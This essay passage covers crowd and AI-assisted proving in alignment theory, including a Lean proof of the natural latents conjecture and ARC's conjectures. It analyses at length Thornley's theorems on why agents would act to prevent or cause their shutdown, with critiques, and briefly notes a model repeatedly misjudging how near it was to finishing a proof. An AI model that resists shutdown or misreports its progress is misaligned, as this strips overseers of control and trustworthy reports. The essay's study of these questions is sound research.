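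Harwood and Gillen had no promising leads left. They found it frustrating that such a simple problem was so difficult, and suggested that an automated theorem prover might solve it within a year or two.

### A proof from language models

Settling the conjecture took seven months. Lorell spent about a month trying different ways of getting language models to write statements and proofs in Lean, and on 11 August 2026 he announced that the conjecture was true with C = 1771. He compared his approach to that of Resolution, a new nonprofit that expects AI systems to do much of the proving.

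Lorell published the Lean files without a written proof, joking that the argument was not presentable. He did not try to explain where the constant 1771 comes from. He and others had seen ratios of about 1.84 in numerical tests, so he expected the true constant to be close to 2.

Several other people had been trying the same thing. One had prompted Anthropic's Claude Fable in the background for about two weeks, until it produced a claimed proof of a similar result with a large constant. The researcher then asked it to formalize the argument, but gave up after a week in which the model found and repaired flaw after flaw while repeatedly estimating that it needed only a couple more sessions. Another had been spending leftover AI usage on the problem before each weekly limit reset. One success among these attempts is little evidence of how often such attempts succeed.

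A commenter on Lorell's announcement raised the usual worry about Lean, that the AI might have proved something other than what Lorell intended. There was an unusually good answer this time because another participant had independently written a formal statement of the conjecture, without AI and before the announcement. A little extra code was enough to derive that statement from Lorell's files. The participant also ran the result through a checker designed to resist deliberate tricks, and so did not have to trust anything an AI had written.

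### From 1771 to 96

The theorem included a constant that anyone could try to lower, and people started immediately. A contributor used Claude Fable to lower it to 698. An AI-assisted review confirmed the proof but found that the main theorem in the files still gave 1771, because the contributor had improved an intermediate quantity without updating the final statement. A later contribution lowered the constant to 96. Another reader opened a prediction market on how low it would be by the end of September.

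GitHub contributor satchlj doubted that 1.84 was the true value and raised the lower bound to 1.948, which showed that earlier numerical searches had missed the worst cases. The lowest constant announced in the discussion is 96, so the best possible constant lies between 1.948 and 96.

The same contributor extended the theorem to any number of observed variables, mainly with GPT-5.6, though the constant then depends on the number of variables. With more than two variables, redundancy can mean that each variable alone is enough to recover the latent, or only that all the variables except one are enough. The contributor had intended the first meaning but noticed after announcing the result that the initial proof, which Lean had correctly accepted, covered only the second. The contributor later formalized both versions and everything in between.

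One reader disliked that the theorem adds the errors together and proposed a stronger version. In this version, any stochastic latent would have a deterministic counterpart that leaves over no more shared information than the stochastic one, and whose other two errors are larger by at most a constant factor. Claude Opus 5, prompted by another commenter, found a counterexample that can be checked by hand.

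The counterexample again uses a fair bit X and a noisy copy of it. The stochastic latent reveals X with probability 1% and otherwise reveals nothing. It leaves 99% of the 0.531 shared bits unexplained, and its other errors total just 0.0047 bits. A constant latent leaves all 0.531 bits unexplained, which is slightly too much. For every other deterministic latent, the other errors are at least 0.469 bits, a hundred times those of the stochastic latent. If the stochastic latent reveals X only one time in a thousand, the ratio rises to a thousand, so no constant factor is large enough. The example does not refute the original conjecture, because the stochastic latent's errors total about 0.530 bits, almost the same as the constant latent's.

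The reader accepted the counterexample and began looking for a weaker statement that might still be true. Gowers had hoped for this kind of exchange in 2009, when he argued that somebody in a crowd would quickly see why an idea fails, though in this case a language model found the flaw.

### What each ingredient contributed

The $500 attracted attention but can hardly have paid for the work. If Harwood and Gillen each spent 20 hours reading the failed proof, even the full prize would have come to $12.50 an hour, and they kept working for months afterward. ARIA, a British government research agency, funded Harwood's work. The only people who claimed the first bounty were the two who had offered it, and their proof was wrong. The bounty was still useful, because Wentworth and Lorell had to write down exactly what they wanted in order to offer it, and it was why Harwood and Gillen chose the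 problem.

The forum was most valuable for finding the error in the false proof. Two people found it after setting aside time to go through every step, and one of them had funding. Ordinary readers missed it, and the first responses were mostly congratulations. The forum let the two report the error directly to the people who had made it, and all four could then work on the counterexamples together. Before 2026, readers ruled out several approaches but did not find one that led to a proof.

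Lean would have rejected the August 2025 lemma at the step where the approximation fails. A year later, it let people accept a proof that no one had read closely, and build on it without asking Lorell whether each change was sound. The Equational Theories Project used a proof assistant so that participants could trust work by strangers, while here Lean mainly let people trust work by language models, even when they doubted the models.

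The models did most of the proving. People were probably not about to succeed without them, since those who posed the problem had spent about four months of full effort on it, and Harwood and Gillen had spent several more. It is less clear how much the public work helped. Harwood and Gillen's searches gave good reason to believe that a proof existed, which probably made a month of attempts seem worthwhile. It is unknown whether the proof used any ideas from the forum, since Lorell said he had not studied its internal workings carefully. By contrast, readers of Tao's solution to the Erdős discrepancy problem can see exactly which parts came from Polymath5.

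### A theorem without an explanation

Lorell was the first to complain that his proof explains nothing. He wanted a simpler one, ideally with a recipe for turning a stochastic latent into a deterministic one. The failed 2025 proof had at least described a rough procedure: redraw the latent, improve it as far as possible, and merge some of its values. A reader asked whether the problem was so hard because mathematicians lack some intermediate theory or because the conjecture itself is unnatural. Lorell didn't know, but hoped a simpler proof would show which.

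This is why the constant matters to him. If the true value is about 2, a proof that gives 500 probably relies on steps that have little to do with why the theorem holds, but a proof that gets close to 2 would have to follow the problem's real structure. The researcher who had given up on Claude Fable promised to spend as long as it took to understand a proof with a small constant.

A large constant also makes the theorem less informative about particular cases. For the bit and its noisy copy, C = 1771 guarantees a deterministic latent with a total error of at most about 476 bits, and C = 96 lowers that bound to about 26 bits. A copy of X has an error of less than half a bit. With C = 96, the bound is informative only when the best stochastic latent has less than 1/96 of the error of each of three simple latents: a constant, a copy of X and a copy of Y. This condition is demanding for real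 data, where natural latents are usually approximate.

The reader who proposed the stronger version had spent a great many tokens on the problem, but doubted that it was particularly important for the wider study of natural abstractions, the concepts that many kinds of mind should come to share. They saw the problem mostly as an enjoyable challenge. By contrast, in August 2025 Wentworth and Lorell had expected the theorem to be the foundation of their later work.

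Events in between support the contributor's view more than that of the people who posed the problem. *Natural Latents* kept its deterministic definitions after the proof failed, and its theorems about translation between agents did not depend on the conjecture. The failure removed only the assurance that the simpler definitions cover nearly everything the older ones did. The theorem now restores that assurance in principle, but its constant of 96 makes it usable only when the errors are very small. It also does not help determine whether a given AI system's concepts are natural latents.

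## What the successful projects shared, and which alignment problems have it

The table scores the nine cases on five features. Most of these features also appear in the Equational Theories Project organisers' list of reasons for the project's success.

| Case | Well-posed | Modular | Progress measure | Cheap checking | Committed leader | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polymath1 | Yes | No | No | No | Yes | New proof of a known theorem |
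| Polymath8 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Bound down from 70,000,000 to 246 |
| The nine stalled Polymath projects | Mostly | Rarely | Sometimes | No | Yes | Partial results, no main goal reached |
| Equational theories and BB(5) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Answers to both main questions |
| Erdős problems website | Mostly | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Many solutions, lately from AI systems |
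| Agent foundations forums | Sometimes | No | No | Partly | No | Several theorems |
| Contest on eliciting latent knowledge | No | No | No | No | Yes | No solution |
| ARC's estimation contest | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Much better scores, mainly from sampling |
| Natural latents bounty | Yes | No | From August 2026 | From August 2026 | Yes | Proof by language models |

A precise statement comes closest to being necessary. Every theorem discussed here had one, though this is partly true by definition, because nobody can prove a statement that hasn't been written down. It is far from sufficient, since most of the stalled Polymath projects had one too. They also had committed leaders, often the same people who led the successful projects, so leadership doesn't explain why some projects stalled. Nor is a leader always needed, since the theorem about cooperating programs came out of a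 forum where nobody was in charge.

Modularity and easy checking seem to affect who can take part more than whether the work succeeds. Polymath1 had neither, and about six specialists finished the proof. The projects that had both could use work from dozens or hundreds of strangers. A progress measure keeps people busy while a method still has room for improvement, but nobody could improve the numbers that Polymath4, Polymath6 and Polymath10 set out to improve.

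Success probably depended most on whether the necessary methods already existed, which the table leaves out. Polymath8 began with Zhang's new theorem, while Polymath5 stopped two years before anyone proved the theorem it needed. People usually find out whether the methods existed only afterwards. Entropy methods, for example, were available throughout Polymath11, but no participant saw how to use them.

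One exception among the nine cases is enough to refute a claim that some feature is necessary or sufficient, but the nine cannot show how much each feature helps. Five yes-or-no features allow 32 combinations, and nine cases can cover at most nine of them. The cases are also not independent, since Terence Tao took part in all five from pure mathematics. Anyone filling in the table today knows how each project ended, and may remember the successful ones as better organised for that reason. The last row is weak evidence about crowds, because language models did most of the proving.

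### Seven current problems

These features are still useful for considering what outsiders could do with a problem. In the next table, "open" means that nobody appears to have published a solution. This is weaker evidence that a problem is unsolved than it used to be, now that AI companies release hundreds of results at a time.

| Question | Well-posed? | Useful partial result | Who could check it | December 2026 |
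|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do all surprising circuits have short explanations? | Yes | A checking program that nobody can fool | Complexity theorists | Open |
| Can a "mechanistic" estimator always beat sampling? | In its formal versions | Estimators for particular problems | Probability theorists, Lean | A formal version is false |
| Which learning rate makes honesty win a debate? | Not yet | A proof for one game and one training rule | Game theorists | Open |
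| Is there a rich language of hypotheses that allows fast planning? | Nearly | An algorithm or hardness proof for one language | Learning theorists | Open |
| Does the geometry of training predict changes in honesty? | Only in part | An experiment that predicts a change in advance | Machine-learning researchers | Open |
| What would follow if a program gave a different output? | No | A definition that avoids known absurdities | Decision theorists | Open |
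| How can an agent be useful and still accept shutdown? | In narrow versions | A theorem about which conditions conflict | Decision theorists, Lean | Theorems, but no agreed definition |

### The no-coincidence conjecture

If the digit 3 made up 11% of the digits of π instead of 10%, mathematicians would expect to find a reason. Timothy Gowers has proposed the general principle that when an apparently outrageous coincidence happens in mathematics, there is a reason for it. ARC's plan for neural networks relies on the similar belief that surprising behaviour always comes from some structure in the weights.

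The Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle* turns the belief into a conjecture about reversible circuits. These are networks of logic gates in which every gate can be undone, so no two inputs give the same output. A circuit that turns 3n bits into 3n bits counts as surprising if no input ending in n zeros gives an output ending in n zeros.

With n = 10, about a million inputs end in ten zeros. If the circuit scrambled them at random, each would have a 1 in 1,024 chance of producing an output that also ends in ten zeros, so we would expect about a thousand such outputs. The chance of getting none is roughly e⁻¹⁰²⁴, or 1 in 10⁴⁴⁵. Yet some circuits produce none for a simple reason. For example, a circuit that flips every bit turns the ten final zeros into ten final ones.

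The conjecture is that there is a fast program that reads a circuit and a short explanation, then accepts or rejects the explanation. The program must accept at least one explanation for each surprising circuit and reject every explanation for 99% of random circuits. "Fast" and "short" mean that the program's running time and the explanation's length grow no faster than some fixed power of the circuit's size.

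ARC needed several attempts to find this statement. In the first version, the coincidence was a circuit that outputs 1 for every input. But many kinds of random circuit almost always give a constant answer, so this is not surprising. A program could also do well by trying a few random inputs and ignoring the explanation. A second version prevented this but still relied on random circuits that do not behave randomly enough. Reversible circuits seem to solve both problems.

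A reader of the published version asked whether the 99% referred to all random circuits or only to unsurprising ones. ARC's Jacob Hilton said either reading was fine, because surprising circuits should be extremely rare. He added that ARC would have to abandon the conjecture if they turned out to be common.

If the program had to reject every unsurprising circuit, rather than 99% of random circuits, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP. This is roughly the claim that every puzzle with no solution has a short proof that it has none, and most complexity theorists expect that claim to be false. Allowing mistakes on 1% of random circuits makes the conjecture much weaker, and ARC knew of no earlier work on that version.

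Outsiders have contributed two kinds of partial result. The forum post *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* proves that, under a plausible extra assumption, the conjecture implies arbitrarily stronger versions of itself. Dunbar and Aaronson (2025), in *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, looked for a version closer to ARC's real interest. They showed that wide random neural networks have nearly independent outputs exactly when the function applied at each layer is nonlinear and has an average of zero when its inputs follow a bell curve, so coincidences among such outputs would be surprising too. ReLU, the function in ARC's estimation contest, fails this condition unless shifted downwards. Dunbar and Aaronson take no position on whether the conjecture is true.

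ARC suspects that its no-coincidence conjecture, if true, cannot be proved from the standard axioms of mathematics, because nobody could rule out that some circuit is surprising purely by chance. Progress would then mean proposing a program to check explanations and inviting others to break it. ARC's contest on eliciting latent knowledge worked in much the same way, but people had to judge whether each imagined failure made sense. Here, someone who found explanations that made the program accept ordinary random circuits could demonstrate the flaw by running it. This would suit a public challenge well, but nobody has a program to propose yet.

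### A conjecture refuted in December 2026

The matching sampling principle, the basis of ARC's contest, is still partly informal because nobody has defined "mechanistic". *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators* (Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues, 2026) describes what happened when ARC tried to work around the missing definition during 2026.

The expected squared error of sampling is inversely proportional to the number of samples, so the errors for one sample, two samples, three samples and so on add up to infinity. ARC conjectured that some mechanistic estimator always has a finite sum, which would make it slightly but definitely better than sampling. Researchers could then have told AI systems to search for any estimator with a finite sum, a purely formal target, in the hope that it would be mechanistic.

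The researchers and their visitors found such estimators for several problems, including estimating what fraction of all true-or-false assignments satisfies a random logical formula. After about six months of work on the topic, they were about to publish when an internal OpenAI model found a counterexample to a formal version of the conjecture. ARC verified the counterexample in Lean. The main version is therefore very likely false too, although a complete disproof may need an additional assumption that certain computations are hard.

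ARC estimates that the conjecture took about a person-year of work and considers this a strategic mistake, even given what it knew at the time. It thinks it should have foreseen that AI systems would soon have a good chance of solving such a problem, and it is now putting more effort into conceptual work and writing. The formal target was also imperfect, because methods that replace random inputs with evenly spread ones, as leading entries in the contest did, often beat sampling in the same way without being mechanistic.

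A precise problem statement lets strangers help, and it now also lets a model solve the problem before they get to it. ARC still had to study the counterexample to decide whether it exploited a loophole in the wording. It concluded that the obstacle was fundamental, but that it did not rule out weaker conjectures such as the matching sampling principle.

### Questions from the Alignment Project

The UK's AI Security Institute publishes lists of research questions through its Alignment Project. One list, *Learning Theory*, separates established problems from new questions on which the institute knew of no earlier work. Many items ask researchers to find a theory or formalize a hypothesis, so they are closer to requests to formulate a problem than to problems a volunteer could solve.

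Several of the problems concern debate, a proposed way of supervising AI systems that know more than their supervisors. Two systems argue about a question and a less capable judge picks the winner, in the hope that honesty is the best strategy. One problem is to find a critical learning rate (the size of the steps taken in training) that guarantees convergence to an equilibrium where honesty is optimal.

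A very simple game shows why this is not yet well-posed. Let one player choose a number x and try to make the product xy small, while the other chooses y and tries to make it large. The equilibrium is x = y = 0. Suppose that in each round both players take a step of size η in the direction that helps them:

new x = x − ηy, new y = y + ηx

Squaring and adding shows that x² + y² grows by a factor of 1 + η² each round, so the players move away from the equilibrium at every learning rate. Other games and training rules do converge, so the answer depends on choices the question doesn't specify. A theorem about one specified game and rule would be a reasonable start, and a game theorist could check it without knowing much about AI safety.

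Convergence would not be enough, because existing theory about one form of debate gives honesty in all but a fraction ε of cases. If ε is one in a thousand, a system that makes a million decisions will be dishonest in about a thousand of them, and a single dishonest decision might be disastrous. The institute asks how to limit what a system can do when it is dishonest.

A question related to Vanessa Kosoy's learning-theoretic agenda is closer to a theorem. An ideal learner would treat every possible program as a hypothesis about its environment and give shorter programs more weight, but no computer can do this. The institute asks for a restricted language of hypotheses that still favours simple ones. In this language, a computer should be able to find the best plan and calculate how much the learner loses by not knowing its environment in advance, both in time that grows no faster than a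 fixed power of the description's length.

The time limit is precise, but a language that could describe only coin tosses would probably meet it, so somebody still has to specify how much the language must be able to express. Kosoy has proposed specific candidate languages. For each one, a fast algorithm or a proof that none exists would be a definite result, and people could work on different languages separately.

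### Singular learning theory and logical counterfactuals

Singular learning theory studies how the shape of a network's loss, its error as a function of its weights, affects what the network learns. A central quantity is the learning coefficient, which measures how quickly the set of weights with loss below a threshold shrinks as the threshold is lowered. If a network has a single weight w and its loss is w², the loss is below 0.0001 on an interval of width 0.02. If the loss is w⁴, the interval has width 0.2. The width is proportional to the square root of the threshold in the first case and to its fourth root in the second, so the learning coefficients are 1/2 and 1/4.

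The Alignment Project's list includes the question of whether such coefficients, measured during training, can predict abrupt changes in a model's capability or honesty. Because honesty, unlike the coefficient, has no exact definition, the answer will have to come largely from experiments.

AI systems have made quick progress on the pure mathematics behind the theory. Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 478* that Resolution used AI agents to formalize the resolution of singularities, a deep theorem that lets mathematicians replace a shape that has sharp points or crossings with a smooth one while keeping track of how the two correspond. A researcher and several agents first wrote a 112-page plan that divided the proof into small steps. Other agents then wrote about 600,000 lines of Lean in roughly a week, at an estimated cost of $135,000. Resolution has already used this library to extend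 parts of singular learning theory. The work was modular and easy to check, like the Equational Theories Project, but it was done by one researcher's agents rather than a crowd.

Logical counterfactuals are the least precisely defined of the seven problems. They concern what would happen if a program gave an output other than the one it actually gives. Suppose an agent can take $5 or $10, and somebody proves from its code that it will take the $5. In ordinary logic, "if it takes the $10, it gets nothing" is then true, because any if-then statement with a false condition is true. An agent that relied on such statements could justify a bad choice. It needs a different meaning of "if", and researchers have no agreed way to tell whether a proposed meaning is the right one.

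### From corrigibility to a theorem

The shutdown problem shows how people can turn an informal question into theorems. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) calls an AI system corrigible if it cooperates with whatever its creators consider a correction. No one can prove much about this description, because it depends on what people would consider a correction.

They therefore studied an agent with a shutdown button. They write in their abstract, reproduced in MIRI's *New paper* (2014), that even for this problem no proposal had met all of their intuitive requirements, and that it remained wide open. Arbital's *Utility indifference* addresses the still narrower question of how to make an agent switch from one goal to another when someone presses a button. The agent must preserve the button and must not cause or prevent the press.

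Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, asked what any agent with sensible preferences would do about such a button. His conversion has four steps.

1. He kept the button and dropped the other parts of corrigibility. His agent doesn't have to repair the button, let people modify its design, or make sure that any new agents it creates accept shutdown too.
2. He replaced the AI system with an agent that has beliefs about what its actions will lead to, and preferences over possible futures and over gambles between them.
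3. He gave the agent three options: leave the button alone, try to prevent the pressing, or try to cause it. The choice changes only the probability that someone presses the button.
4. He assumed six conditions. The agent prefers a better chance of an outcome it likes more, and it does not care whether it has tampered with the button. The other four require it to think one step ahead and to have consistent preferences.

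Suppose the button has a 50% chance of being pressed if the agent leaves it alone, 10% if the agent tries to prevent the press, and 90% if it tries to cause the press. An agent that prefers to keep running then gets its preferred outcome 50%, 90% or 10% of the time, respectively. Because it doesn't mind having tampered with the button, only these chances matter to it, so it tries to prevent the press. By the same reasoning, an agent that prefers to shut down tries to cause the press.

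This leaves agents that are indifferent between the two outcomes. Thornley shows that a useful agent with complete preferences will rarely be indifferent. An agent's preferences are complete if, for any two options, it either prefers one or values them exactly equally.

Imagine an agent that discovers facts. Its life can be short or long, and it can find 0 to 5 facts in either, which gives 36 pairs of one short life and one long life. Suppose it values a short life with 3 facts exactly as much as a long life with 2. It prefers a short life with 4 facts to one with 3, so it must also prefer the short life with 4 to that long life. Each long life can therefore tie with at most one short life, so there are at most 6 ties. In the other 30 or more pairs, the agent cares which life it gets.

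Thornley also proves that patient agents will give something up to influence the shutdown button. Suppose an agent is willing to find fewer facts today to find more tomorrow, and would rather continue than shut down. By transitivity, it would rather find fewer facts today and continue than find more today and shut down. More patient agents are willing to give up more.

The theorems made the problem far more suitable for outsiders, because a philosopher can check them without knowing how neural networks are trained. They also narrow the search for a solution, because an agent that reliably doesn't interfere with the shutdown button must violate at least one of their conditions. Thornley considered each condition and found none that was clearly both feasible and helpful to drop. Dropping completeness was the most promising option, which led him to agents with no preference between shorter and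 longer lives.

### What the conversion lost

Thorstad objects that nobody in Thornley's setting ever asks the agent to shut down. He adds a step in which a person may make such a request before the agent acts. An agent with reasonable beliefs would treat the request as evidence that something is wrong.

Suppose the agent expects a benefit of 10 from continuing. Because of the request, it comes to believe that continuing has a 20% chance of causing harm worth −100 instead. Continuing is then worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 100 = −12, so the agent would rather shut down. The theorem is still true, but it now implies that the agent will try to get its button pressed.

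This works only if the agent cares about the harm and believes the person. Defenders of the original argument can reply that a dangerous agent may do neither. Thorstad accepts that this would restore the conclusion, but says they would need to state the assumption and argue for it. Thornley worries that designers cannot yet verify what an agent cares about. He makes a similar point about training agents to dislike tampering, because the concept is complicated and it is hard to see how anyone could be confident that an agent had learned a strong and general enough version of it. The disagreement is about how real systems learn, which neither man's mathematics can settle.

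*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) formalizes the problem as a person sending a machine a message that contains both their preferences and an instruction about shutdown. The machine can block its shutdown or cause it, and its objective is to satisfy the person's preferences. This formalization includes the communication that Thornley left out, but it also assumes a concern for people that he was unwilling to take for granted.

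The meaning of "useful" also changed from the ordinary one. Thorstad describes experiments in which Carissa Cullen and colleagues trained small agents to follow Thornley's proposal. The agents collect coins on a grid, where pressing a button makes the game longer. The researchers reward them for choosing each length equally often and for collecting as many coins as possible in the time they have. They measure an agent's usefulness by comparing its result only with the best possible result for a game of the same length.

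Suppose a short game offers 1 coin and a long one offers 100. An agent that chooses each half the time and collects every coin in the game it chose gets a perfect usefulness score, but it averages 50.5 coins, about half what it could get by always choosing the long game. Thorstad points out that such losses can be arbitrarily large. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure differs from everyday usefulness. Whether the loss is acceptable depends on how likely agents are to resist shutdown without this training, which the theorems do not establish.

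### The argument over definitions

The shutdown problem supports a serious objection to open collaboration in alignment theory. If the hard part is finding the right definitions, crowds may have little to offer, because they have rarely found any. In the cases from pure mathematics, the important definitions existed before volunteers arrived, as the definition of a Turing machine did before the Busy Beaver Challenge. In alignment theory, small teams or individuals supplied most of the definitions that led to theorems, including logical inductors, natural latents and Thornley's account of shutdown. The forum discussion of cooperating programs comes closest to an exception, since several people reformulated the question before anyone proved the theorem.

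This is plausibly because people can prove different lemmas without consulting each other, but the parts of a definition have to fit together and serve a purpose that everyone involved understands. Even specialists often fail to find a suitable definition. Michael Winer of ARC writes that nobody has turned one of ARC's hopes, detecting when a model does well for the wrong reasons, into a mathematically well-defined conjecture.

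Organisers have also tried paying for definitions. *Announcing AI Alignment Awards* offered awards for more concrete definitions of corrigibility or goal misgeneralisation, while warning that the contest might confuse people. Thornley won the contest's largest prize, so an open call can find someone who is good at this work, though he still did the work himself.

Defenders of open collaboration can reply that criticizing proposed definitions in public is also useful, and much easier to divide among many people. A critic needs only one example that meets the definition but clearly shouldn't, or that fails it but clearly should meet it. Abram Demski's troll was such an example, and Sam Eisenstat later found an account of mathematical belief that it does not refute. ARC expects similar criticism of its no-coincidence conjecture, and says it would revise the statement if someone found a trivial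 way to satisfy it.

Thorstad's treatment of another shutdown theorem illustrates this. Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar assume that training is equally likely to produce any goal that leads to the best behaviour in the situations an agent met during training. They then describe new situations in which most of these goals favour avoiding shutdown. Thorstad applies this assumption to an agent that has learned not to steal garden snakes and now meets an unattended albino snake. Because the situation is new, the assumption implies that the agent is as likely to have a goal that favours stealing the snake as one that favours walking away. The theorem's proof is correct, but current AI systems generalise much better than this, so the theorem is weak evidence about them.

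The reply is right, but it gives the public a smaller role than Gowers hoped for in 2009. Criticism can rule out a bad definition without producing a better one. ARC's contest on eliciting latent knowledge produced many proposals and counterexamples but no definition. The most effective critics have also been specialists, and a casual reader probably would not have thought of the troll.

AI systems can now also find many of the counterexamples. Someone still has to decide whether a counterexample shows that an idea is wrong or just badly worded, and others can question that decision only if they understand the example. Hilton and colleagues published a short AI-written summary of theirs rather than spend the time needed to present it properly. The summary is detailed enough for GPT-6 Astra to reconstruct a counterexample, but few human readers could use it to challenge ARC's view of what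 the result means.
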